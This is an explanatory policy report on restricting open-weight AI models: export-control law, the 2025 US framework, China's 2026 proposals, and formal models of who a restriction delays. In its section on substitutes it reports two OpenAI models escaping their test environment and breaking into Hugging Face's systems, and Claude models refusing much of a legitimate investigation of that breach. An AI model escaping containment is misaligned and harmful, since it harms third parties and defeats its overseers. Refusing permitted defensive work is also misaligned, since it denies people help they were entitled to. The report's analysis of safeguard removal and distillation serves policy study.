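# Can access to open AI models be restricted selectively without harming innovation?

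## Open-weight models, export controls and the ways a restriction can be targeted

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine what it does, are available for anyone to download. Whoever has the weights can run and modify the model without asking the developer. Companies in China, the United States and France publish such models, and the best of them are now nearly as good as the best models anyone sells. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, independent evaluators placed it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing. The release reopened an argument in Washington over whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips.

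Export controls are a familiar way for governments to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. They require government permission before goods, software or technology pass to foreign countries or foreign persons. They rely on someone who controls the transfer to each recipient, and a public download has no such intermediary. Some proposals therefore call for targeted restrictions, which limit access only for certain recipients, models, capabilities, countries of origin or channels. Whether such restrictions can work, and how much they would harm people who build on open models, depends a good deal on how models circulate and what the law counts as an export.

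### Who controls a model after release

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) places AI models on a spectrum of openness. At one end are closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, whose developers keep the weights and let users send in questions and get answers back. At the other end are open-source models, whose developers disclose the training data, code and weights. Open-weight models sit in between. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that companies often call a release "open source" when they have shared only the weights. The weights matter most for questions of control, because they hold the result of the expensive training and users need them to adapt the model.

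Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which runs the downloaded weights on its own computers and sells access. That makes three arrangements:

| | Who can monitor use | Who can modify the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer or its approved host | The developer; customers only with the tools it offers | The developer, for one customer or for all |
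| Open-weight model at a hosting company | The host | The host, and anyone who downloads a separate copy | The host, from its own service only |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | The user | The user | The user |

A hosted version of an open-weight model can look like a closed model to a customer, and the host can keep logs, block requests and close accounts. But if one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another or download the weights.

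Withdrawal is where the arrangements differ most. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two closed models for every customer after a US government order, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes. Moonshot has no such switch for copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines. Publication is irreversible: a developer can delete its own download page, but it cannot reach the copies. Nor are the files hard to keep. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and at half a byte each they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. (Running a model of that size is much harder than storing it, and takes a group of expensive data-centre chips.)

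A developer's safeguards are not reliable once a model's weights are published. Özcan and colleagues explain that users can remove them cheaply by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data), and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. Contract terms are a poor replacement. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese researchers allegedly used the models for that purpose anyway.

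### The vocabulary of export law

Most of the relevant American law is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export. Foreign persons include foreign companies, foreign governments and anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups such as refugees.

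BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, called a deemed export, as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a Chinese citizen on a work visa in Seattle reads controlled technology on a colleague's screen, their employer has exported it to China.

A licence is the government's permission for a particular export, and companies often don't need one. Nearly everything in the United States is subject to the export regulations, but an export needs a licence only when a further rule requires one because of the item, the destination, the end user or the end use.

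BIS can impose a licence requirement on exports to particular organisations through the Entity List. The list covers foreign organisations that BIS reasonably believes are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy, and every exporter has to check it. An is-informed letter is narrower. BIS (2024) describes it in guidance to industry as a notice to one company or university that specified exports need a licence. It binds only the recipient, who faces the usual penalties for ignoring it. The letter can cover previously uncontrolled items, and BIS has used letters to act before a general rule was ready, as it did with chip companies in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

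The published exclusion takes most public material out of this system. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the regulations once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amended the same part of the regulations, but its summary mentions no change to the exclusion.

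### From a private server to a public download

Suppose an American company trains a model and keeps the weights on a server in Virginia, and BIS has attached a licence requirement to the model. The weights are subject to the regulations from the start, but the company needs no licence to store them or to give them to an American colleague.

Giving a copy of a model's weights to a German engineer in the Virginia office is probably a deemed export. The classification is uncertain because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code (the machine-readable form of a program), and weights do not closely resemble any of these. BIS treated weights as technology in a January 2025 rule that it never enforced.

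Next the company copies the weights to a data centre in Dublin, which is clearly an export. Storing encrypted weights abroad does not necessarily count as one, but a model has to be decrypted to run. A customer in Dubai then sends the Dublin server a question and gets an answer. This access does not fit the older definitions of an export well, because no weights have moved. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, an is-informed letter, covered access as well as the models themselves, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented.

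Up to this point the company decides who gets what, and the government can give the company orders. Then the company posts the weights on Hugging Face, a public repository for models, with no conditions on passing them along. The published exclusion applies. A student in Jakarta and a military laboratory in Beijing can both download the file, and under these regulations neither transfer needs a licence. Even the Entity List is no help, because it restricts only items that are still subject to the regulations. (A model on offer only to people who promise not to redistribute it might not meet the test for publication, so a developer's choice of terms can matter.)

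The exclusion is a policy choice, and it already has exceptions. BIS still controls some encryption software, and files that a machine tool can use to make a gun, after they have been published online. A similar exception for dangerous model weights would give the government a say before an American developer posts them, but it would also raise constitutional questions. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing regime should have First Amendment protections regardless. Even with legal authority over published weights, the government could not recall copies people had already downloaded, so its practical control would still end at publication.

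### Five ways to target a restriction

The oldest method is to restrict by recipient, as the Entity List does. The enforcer has to know the recipient's name and nationality, who owns the company and often the intended use. A business that sells access can collect some of this when it opens an account, but a download page collects very little. The export regulations require more thorough screening for certain encryption products. The website has to check the internet address of each system requesting the software from outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, block foreign governments' addresses, give notice of the export rules and obtain a declaration that the software is not for government use. A foreign official can still get the software by connecting from home and making the declaration, and anyone can get a copy from someone who has already downloaded it.

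Restricting access by model or capability requires a line between ordinary models and dangerous ones. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the January 2025 rule set the line at 10^26 computational operations in training and applied it only to closed-weight models. Enforcing that threshold requires the developer's training records, and computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. A capability threshold would require test results from before release, including tests of what the model could do if others modified it. Model size is easier to observe but is also a rough measure. Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

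Restricting models by country of origin usually means restricting Chinese ones. Export controls govern what leaves a country, so keeping a foreign model out takes an import ban, a limit on use or a rule for government purchasing. The enforcer must know where a set of weights came from, but people can compress, retrain and rename the file. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, offers GLM-5.2 NVFP4, a compressed version of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A ban on Chinese models would have to specify whether it covers Nvidia's version, and whether it covers one that an American start-up has spent six months retraining.

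A government can also restrict the channels through which people access models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that access must pass through and where a government can still impose conditions. The candidates are download sites, hosting companies and the computing power that large models need. An enforcer needs to know which files a download site holds and where else copies exist, and which models a hosting company runs for which customers.

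The November 2026 rule restricts access to computing power by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to certain overseas data centres. It covers those that remotely supply significant volumes of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, somebody also has to find out what the chips are computing. Such a control can hinder a company that wants to train a large model or run one at scale, but it does not restrict the use of a model small enough to run on a laptop.

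The last option is a defender-first window, which gives selected defenders a model before everyone else so that they can fix flaws before attackers use it to find them. The enforcer needs to know which defenders to trust, how long the repairs will take and how soon someone else will release a comparable model. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. After Kimi K3, a window based on the upper figure would probably be too long.

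### Substitutes, distillation and marginal risk

All five methods can work as intended and still achieve little if the people they exclude can turn to a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them adequate capability. Brookings gives an example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. It then used GLM-5.2 NVFP4, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened. The substitute only had to be good enough for the job, not the strongest model available, and the same is true for an attacker.

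Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, is one way to create substitutes. A company might train its own smaller model on a closed model's answers to a million programming problems. The closed model's weights never leave its developer's servers, so a control on transferring weights would not cover this. If the company then publishes its own model, anyone can download a model with some of the closed model's abilities.

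Substitutes also affect how much danger a release adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, uses marginal risk as the test for open models, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A new model that can write a convincing scam email adds little marginal risk in that area, since plenty of older models can too. The marginal risk is large if the model lets a novice break into hospital software through flaws nobody knew about, and no other available tool does. The test is weaker when developers release models in quick succession, because each may add only a little to the one before, yet a year of such releases can add up to a large change.

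### What counts as harm to innovation

Measuring "harm to innovation" requires breaking it into more specific effects. Follow-on research can be measured by the papers and modified models that others publish, and new firms by the number of companies that build on open models and the money they raise. Cost is what a user pays for a given task, and Brookings argues that open models can be much cheaper over time than continual payments to a closed provider. Security work includes outside scrutiny of the models and investigations like the one at Hugging Face. Competition depends on how many suppliers a customer can choose from, and the spread of a country's technology abroad depends on whose models foreign developers adopt. A restriction can affect these differently. For example, a ban on Chinese models might win American suppliers more customers at home while raising costs for the start-ups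 that had been using the Chinese ones.

Özcan and colleagues found little direct evidence on the value of open-weight models when they reviewed it in 2025. They cited measures of activity, such as the more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face and the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. For economic value, they relied on research in related fields, including an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. That estimate covers decades of ordinary software, so it is a weak guide to the economic cost of restricting a few advanced models.

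A restriction can also shift innovation to another supplier's model rather than end it. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi builds a crop-disease app on an American open-weight model, and a new rule cuts off its access. If the start-up moves to a Chinese model within a fortnight, the app survives and the start-up loses two weeks of work. The United States loses a user, which reduces the spread of its technology but hardly affects innovation worldwide. If no other model is good enough, the app disappears, which is a loss by either measure. Download figures for the American model would look the same in both cases.

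Congress has made it US policy, by statute, to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a law student's article, draws three tests for emerging technologies from the statute: how far the technology is developing abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread.

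### The dispute

People who favour restriction begin with the fact that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews are ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A person with the weights can remove such safeguards. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear proof of harm could be a serious mistake. On this view, an imperfect restriction can still be worth having if it delays an adversary or holds at the few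 chokepoints that remain.

Opponents reply that the restriction would fail to stop its targets and would harm everyone else. Tony Peng, an AI reporter quoted by Tech Policy Press, expects that published weights would spread worldwide in minutes and that a US ban would therefore stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. In August 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). Brookings sees little or no evidence that Chinese open-weight models threaten security, and warns that penalising open models at home would hand leadership in them to other countries. It draws a comparison with electric cars, saying that US tariffs kept Chinese cars out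 and left American buyers with higher prices and less choice, while Chinese makers went on to dominate markets elsewhere.

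## What American and Chinese rules on AI models have covered and exempted

Officials in Washington and Beijing have tried to write selective rules for AI models. The American rules controlled weights that developers keep private and exempted weights that anyone can download. Chinese drafters have proposed similar rules, but a company would need a licence, normally granted automatically, to publish its largest models. Both countries' drafters left foreign customers free to use models over the internet.

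### The 2024 advice against restricting open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on information policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The report covered powerful general-purpose models that have both civilian and dangerous uses. The agency compared restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restricting the wide availability of weights "at this time".

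One reason, NTIA (2024) explained in a fact sheet released with the report, was that open weights let developers build on and adapt earlier work, which puts AI tools within reach of small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals. The advice applied to the models then available and could change. The agency wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and act if the results justified it.

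The plan depended on the government watching the field closely, but NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively. A good part of the recommendation was therefore about building that capacity. Even with better monitoring, some dangers become apparent only after a model is released, and by then the evidence can justify restricting only the next one.

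### The January 2025 control on closed weights

Six months later the Commerce Department did restrict model weights, but only those that developers had not published. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued on 15 January in the last week of the Biden administration, expanded the controls on advanced chips and created a new export classification, 4E091, for model weights. Exporters look up these classifications to see whether they need a licence. The new one covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not.

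The drafters controlled weights because weights are the hardest part of a model to obtain by other means. An adversary can often find a model's architecture and code in public documents, or reverse-engineer them, but they produce nothing useful without trained weights. Training the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months.

The drafters measured computation because performance tends to rise with it. Developers also fix a computing budget before training starts, so a company could tell early whether its next model would need a licence. BIS said it would consider better measures if any appeared.

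BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because, as far as it could tell, adversaries could not get models above that level elsewhere. Models trained with less computation were already on servers around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so BIS thought that controlling them "would be ineffective". It expected the next generation of models to lower the barriers to dangerous activities significantly.

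BIS required a licence to send these weights to any country, then made exceptions. It started with the whole world because Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and because a thief can copy stolen weights anywhere in an instant. The exceptions sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, had the best terms. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, had the worst. All other countries, including Brazil and India, were in the middle.

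The middle group had its own terms for chips. Small orders needed no licence, larger ones counted against a national quota for 2025 to 2027, and data centres that met security standards could qualify for many more chips. The rules on weights treated the middle group much more like China. By default, BIS would refuse an application to send controlled weights to a Brazilian company, just as it would for a Chinese one. The remaining difference was an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured country keep weights in Brazil but not in China.

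If BIS had been enforcing the rule, an American developer that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations could have kept the weights in its own data centre in São Paulo without a licence, as long as the site met the security requirements. It would have needed a licence to install them on a Brazilian bank's servers in the same city, and BIS would probably have refused. The bank could still have used the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers, because the rule put no new restrictions on API access.

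That arrangement makes sense if the main danger is losing the weights. It does much less to prevent distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs and doesn't require its weights. The drafters assumed that adversaries without thousands of advanced chips could not train comparable models, but distillation offers at least a partial way around that barrier. BIS knowingly accepted open API access to allow beneficial uses abroad. How much this weakens the controls depends on how much ability distillation can transfer and how well developers detect customers who attempt it.

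The control also covered some models trained outside the United States. A closed model trained in France on chips made with American technology would have needed a licence if it crossed the threshold. Compressing or fine-tuning it later on uncontrolled equipment would not have taken it outside the rule. The drafters waived the deemed-export requirement for employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured country, so a Chinese citizen at an American developer could have gone on working with the weights. The waiver reduced protection against insiders, but without it developers would probably have needed licences for many of their own engineers.

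### The exemption for published weights

A developer that needed a licence to give a model's weights to a Brazilian bank could avoid the requirement by publishing them for everyone. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented this as a virtue, saying that the rule did not "in any way inhibit the publication" of open weights.

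BIS set no limit on publishing model weights, which makes them available to everyone, even though it called the potential risk from a single diversion of closed weights "extreme". The drafters had factual grounds for this apparent inconsistency. No open-weight model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. The exemption therefore had little practical effect at the time.

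The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also described the benefits of open weights. Small research groups could use them to study model safety and defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that need expertise the leading developers lack, such as foreign-language translation. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models' risks for themselves. By contrast, BIS said, the capabilities of closed models are available only to the developer, those who negotiate access and anyone who steals the weights. It concluded that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now", and that the government would keep watching.

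Part of that reasoning no longer holds, because after Kimi K3 officials could not assume that open models were well behind closed ones. The argument that open models bring benefits has held up better and may be stronger now, since researchers and small companies have more capable models to work with. Deleting the exemption from 4E091 would not have been enough to control new releases, because the exclusion for published material would still have applied.

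The rule also exempted anyone who downloaded published weights and trained them further, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The fixed figure, a fifth of the main threshold, applied until matching the best published model took more than 8 × 10^25 operations. If it took 2 × 10^26, the limit rose to 5 × 10^25. A start-up adapting a model to read medical records would use far less computation than the limit allowed. The limit was meant for companies that might use an open model as the starting point for a much larger private one.

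A second provision let the threshold rise as open models improved, though it could not fall below 10^26. It exempted a closed model if its training had used less computation than someone would need to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The reasoning was that an adversary who can download a better model has no incentive to steal a worse one. The AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body, and the Department of Energy would assess the models, although exporters could also classify their own.

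This provision is the most carefully drafted part of the rule. Most export controls go out of date until someone revises them, but this one would have narrowed automatically as open models improved. Foreign companies could also have narrowed American controls by releasing better open models, and no American official would have had a chance to object. If BIS had been enforcing the rule when Moonshot published Kimi K3, the release might have exempted most closed models that performed less well, leaving controls on little more than the best models of the two families that outperformed it.

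The benchmark test is also weak because it uses an aggregate score of general ability, while the rule was meant to prevent specific harms such as help with biological weapons. A closed model could trail the best open model overall and still be better at designing a pathogen. The provision would have exempted that closed model even though the open model could not match it at that task.

### The rule's withdrawal

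Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. Legally, the announcement was only a first step toward rescission, though people commonly call it the rescission itself.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to determine the press release's effect. GAO accepted the department's account that it had started a rulemaking process but taken no final action, and that the framework remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the promise not to enforce the framework was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their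 rules to Congress. The department had not submitted it.

Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies in late February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March without giving a reason, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. People expected the draft to govern worldwide access to AI chips, so it may not have covered model weights.

The new administration dropped the framework before exporters had to comply, so its end is not evidence that such a rule is unworkable. Nobody learned whether BIS could process the licences, whether allied companies would accept the security conditions or whether the link to open models would work as intended.

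### Open weights in the 2026 review framework

The Trump administration's next attempt to oversee advanced models was looser. On 3 June 2026 the president signed an executive order that called for a framework for testing models before release. On 4 August, a few weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3, officials previewed the framework to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Government reviews would be voluntary and would exempt open-weight models. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, a report for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, the officials added that they were considering whether to include open-weight models.

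Lena Park writes on the trade site Forkast that the exemption puts closed developers at a competitive disadvantage, because they face 30-day reviews and compliance costs while DeepSeek, Moonshot and everyone else who publishes weights can release models without any federal check. That probably overstates the burden, since the reviews are voluntary. But a developer that hopes to sell to the government may not feel free to decline one, and a month's delay matters when competitors release new models every few weeks.

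The exemption also fits poorly with the 2024 policy. NTIA wanted the government to leave open models alone but gather evidence about them. A review before release is one of the few ways to gather that evidence in time to affect the decision to publish. If open models skip the review, the government follows NTIA's advice to leave them alone but gives up much of the evidence gathering. Open models probably need the early review more than closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can withdraw it if somebody finds a problem later.

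A wider review, however, would fall mainly on American publishers. Moonshot has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the US government, and a voluntary framework cannot make it do so. An American company that submitted its open-weight model and waited 30 days might lose its users to a Chinese competitor in the meantime. The delay might be worth accepting if the review found serious dangers, but it would do nothing about an equally capable model from Beijing. Officials who want the world to build on American models therefore have some reason to hesitate before widening the review.

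Neither of the binding American measures of 2026 required a licence to publish model weights. The June order to Anthropic covered two closed models, and the November rule covered chips that customers use remotely.

### What China proposed to control

In October 2026 the Chinese government took a step towards deciding whether Chinese AI models will continue to be released. Most of the American argument about these models assumes that they will. China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), announced on 16 October that it and the science ministry planned to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. The public had until 15 November to comment.

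The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), computing clusters and information processing. The proposal restricts models with more than two trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the business news organisation Caixin (财新网). *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation of the supposed "China AI ban" by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, mentions two other criteria: more than 10^26 training operations, the same figure BIS chose, and performance among the world's top ten.

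Which models are covered depends heavily on whether a model has to meet all of these tests or only one. A relatively small model that performs extremely well would fall outside a size limit but could still be covered by a top-ten test. The top ten can also shift while the rules stay the same, somewhat like the American link to the best open model. A model in the top ten this year may drop out next year.

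Other entries apply regardless of model size. China would prohibit exports of models trained on what its data law calls core data, and restrict exports of those trained on the less sensitive category of important data. Agents above a certain level of performance would need an export licence. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibition would also cover agents serving critical infrastructure, national defence or core government affairs, as well as some advanced chip-design technologies.

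The proposal also targets particular abilities, which the American rule did not. It would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. These entries may be the hardest to apply, because general-purpose models that are good at programming tend to be good at finding flaws too. Officials would have to decide whether such a model counts as a restricted technology or merely has a restricted ability. A broad reading would cover many ordinary coding models, while a narrow one might cover only specialised tools.

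### The line between a service and a transfer

A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the controls would apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a transcript from the state broadcaster's news service. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an API, app, website or software subscription receives only its output, so the controls don't cover this use. They also don't cover lightweight versions that run on users' own devices. Installing the full model on a customer's computers abroad moves the technology and needs a licence. A company that runs the model on its own cloud overseas, where it keeps some control, may qualify for an automatic licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the same division between overseas deployment and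 API access.

The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. The spokesperson promised that new open releases would get an automatic licence almost as soon as the company files. The Chinese texts say "open source", which probably includes releases of weights alone. Kimi K3 is above the size limit but would stay exempt because Moonshot published it in July. A successor of the same size would need the automatic licence before Moonshot could post it.

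The closest comparison with the American framework is what each would require of a developer whose closed model is above the threshold:

| What the developer does | US framework of January 2025 (never enforced) | China's proposal of October 2026, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model over the internet | No new restriction | Outside the controls |
| Runs it in its own data centre abroad | No application needed for American and allied companies that meet security conditions, except in Macau and arms-embargoed countries | Licence, which may be automatic |
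| Installs it on a foreign customer's computers | Licence or exception, depending on the customer's location and headquarters | Licence, except for lightweight versions on users' devices |
| Publishes the weights | No licence | Automatic licence |

The American and Chinese governments describe their aims very differently, but both concluded that selling a model's answers is acceptable and that privately handing over a top model's weights is not. They disagree about whether publication should require state approval, even as a formality.

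Both sets of rules also treat countries differently, at least on paper. The American framework ranked countries openly. The Chinese ministry insists that its catalogue does not target any country, but it offers easier terms for some exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and promises support to developing countries. This would be a mild form of restriction by recipient, since it favors partners without naming adversaries.

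### A closing door or a reserve power

News reports disagreed about whether China's export restrictions had taken effect. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), an article for Fortune, reported that they were taking effect, while *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that officials were still considering them. Both headlines were partly right, because the licence requirements were a draft but a temporary duty to register exports began on the day of the announcement.

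Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register with the ministry before it exports any of the listed technologies. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and cases in which a foreign party gains ownership or control of the technology. The duty also applies to deals already under way. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the technology, its destination, its purpose and the expected price. The company must also judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

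Some observers took this as a sign that China was moving to stop AI exports, a view that 玉渊谭天 reports was circulating in the markets and among policy researchers abroad. The view is plausible. Companies that used to publish their largest models without asking anyone would now need a licence, and the thresholds cover the models that foreigners most want. The ministry would also know about sales of technology to foreign buyers before they happened. A government that meant to stop releasing its best models would probably begin with measures like these.

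Chinese officials and the analysts whom Global Times quotes reject this reading. They describe the change as routine maintenance of a catalogue that the government has revised several times since 2001, and say that companies can still export restricted technologies by following the rules. The most concrete evidence comes from 玉渊谭天, which reports that by 22 October two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then completed both open-source releases and licensing deals abroad. It also reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, and that lawyers who took part in the discussions saw technical entries change as companies raised concerns.

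The two registrations are encouraging for anyone who relies on Chinese models, but they are weak evidence of what will happen later. Registration only requires a company to inform the ministry, whereas the ministry can refuse a licence. The companies also registered in the first week, when officials had good reason to show that business would continue. The outlet that reported the registrations is close to the government and was trying to calm fears.

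The most plausible interpretation is that China wants the power to block open releases later but does not intend to use it now, since it deliberately exempted past releases and made future ones easier. Once a company has to file before it publishes, the ministry knows about each release in advance and has a procedure it could use to refuse. Turning an automatic licence into a discretionary one would take much less effort than creating a new control.

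Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate American users assumes that Chinese models will remain available to everyone else. If Beijing withheld its best models, American companies that had built on them would have to find a substitute from France or the United States, even without a US ban. On that view, open American models help protect these companies, and restricting them would make a Chinese restriction more harmful. But Washington would also have less reason to worry that adversaries denied an American model could turn to a Chinese one.

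### From intended scope to effects

These texts are good evidence of what officials meant to regulate, and they suggest that governments can regulate models while considering the people who build on them. The American rule allowed for fine-tuning and set a threshold that could rise with the competition, and the Chinese ministry spent much of its explanation on what it would not control. Governments can draft a selective rule, at least for closed weights.

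The text of a rule does not show all of its effects. A developer might stop training just short of 10^26 operations, or design a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, to avoid needing a licence. It might publish weights that it would otherwise have sold privately, because publishing brings fewer obligations. An "automatic" licence could take an afternoon or three months, and a small company might give up on a release that a large company with lawyers would complete. There is no evidence of these effects from the American framework, because exporters never had to comply with it, and the evidence from China's covers only two companies in one week.

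## What formal models say about whom a restriction delays

Because rules in force have produced so little evidence, researchers have used mathematical models to work out whom a restriction would delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable capability another way. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or run a competing developer's released model on its own chips. A hospital's two-person security team probably can't do any of these. A restriction aimed at the agency may therefore delay the hospital for longer than it delays the agency.

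Opponents of restriction often make this kind of argument. A formal version makes it easier to see what else must be true for publishing a model to be the better policy.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey divides the potential users of a dangerous model into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to seek substitutes when a developer denies them access. Opportunistic adversaries lack those means, and their numbers grow as access gets easier. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that protect computer systems. Their variety matters as well as their number, because they know code, languages and local conditions that one laboratory's security team would not know.

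In Commey's formal model, a laboratory that has already built an AI model chooses among four policies. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and serves approved users. With a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the AI model early and publishes the weights later. It can also publish the weights at once, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Commey assumes that safeguards on published weights hinder some legitimate work and deter only opportunists, because sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards.

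Each policy's score is its benefit to society, minus the harm from attacks and minus a one-time loss for anything irreversible. Harm grows at an increasing rate as the gap widens between what adversaries and defenders can do. Opportunistic misuse adds to this harm. The laboratory may rank the policies differently, since controlled access brings in subscriptions and open weights can undercut a competitor.

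### How long each group waits

The rate λ (lambda) describes how quickly a group finds an adequate substitute for the restricted model, and the group's expected wait is 1/λ years. Rates for separate routes add up, so an adversary with a rate of 0.40 through theft and 0.55 through rival releases has a combined rate of 0.95 and an expected wait of about 1.05 years. Commey uses 0.95 as the baseline for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, whose expected wait is about 1.43 years. Both rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

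A group that finds a substitute sooner has longer to use it. Commey adds up each group's time with access, discounting later years at a rate (ρ) of 0.35, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. A group that finds a substitute at time T has discounted access of e^(−ρT)/ρ. The average over all possible waits is λ/(ρ(λ + ρ)).

At the baseline rates, each group would have 2.86 discounted years of access if the laboratory published the model immediately. A restriction reduces this to about 2.09 years for adversaries and about 1.90 for defenders. Under the formula, a restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

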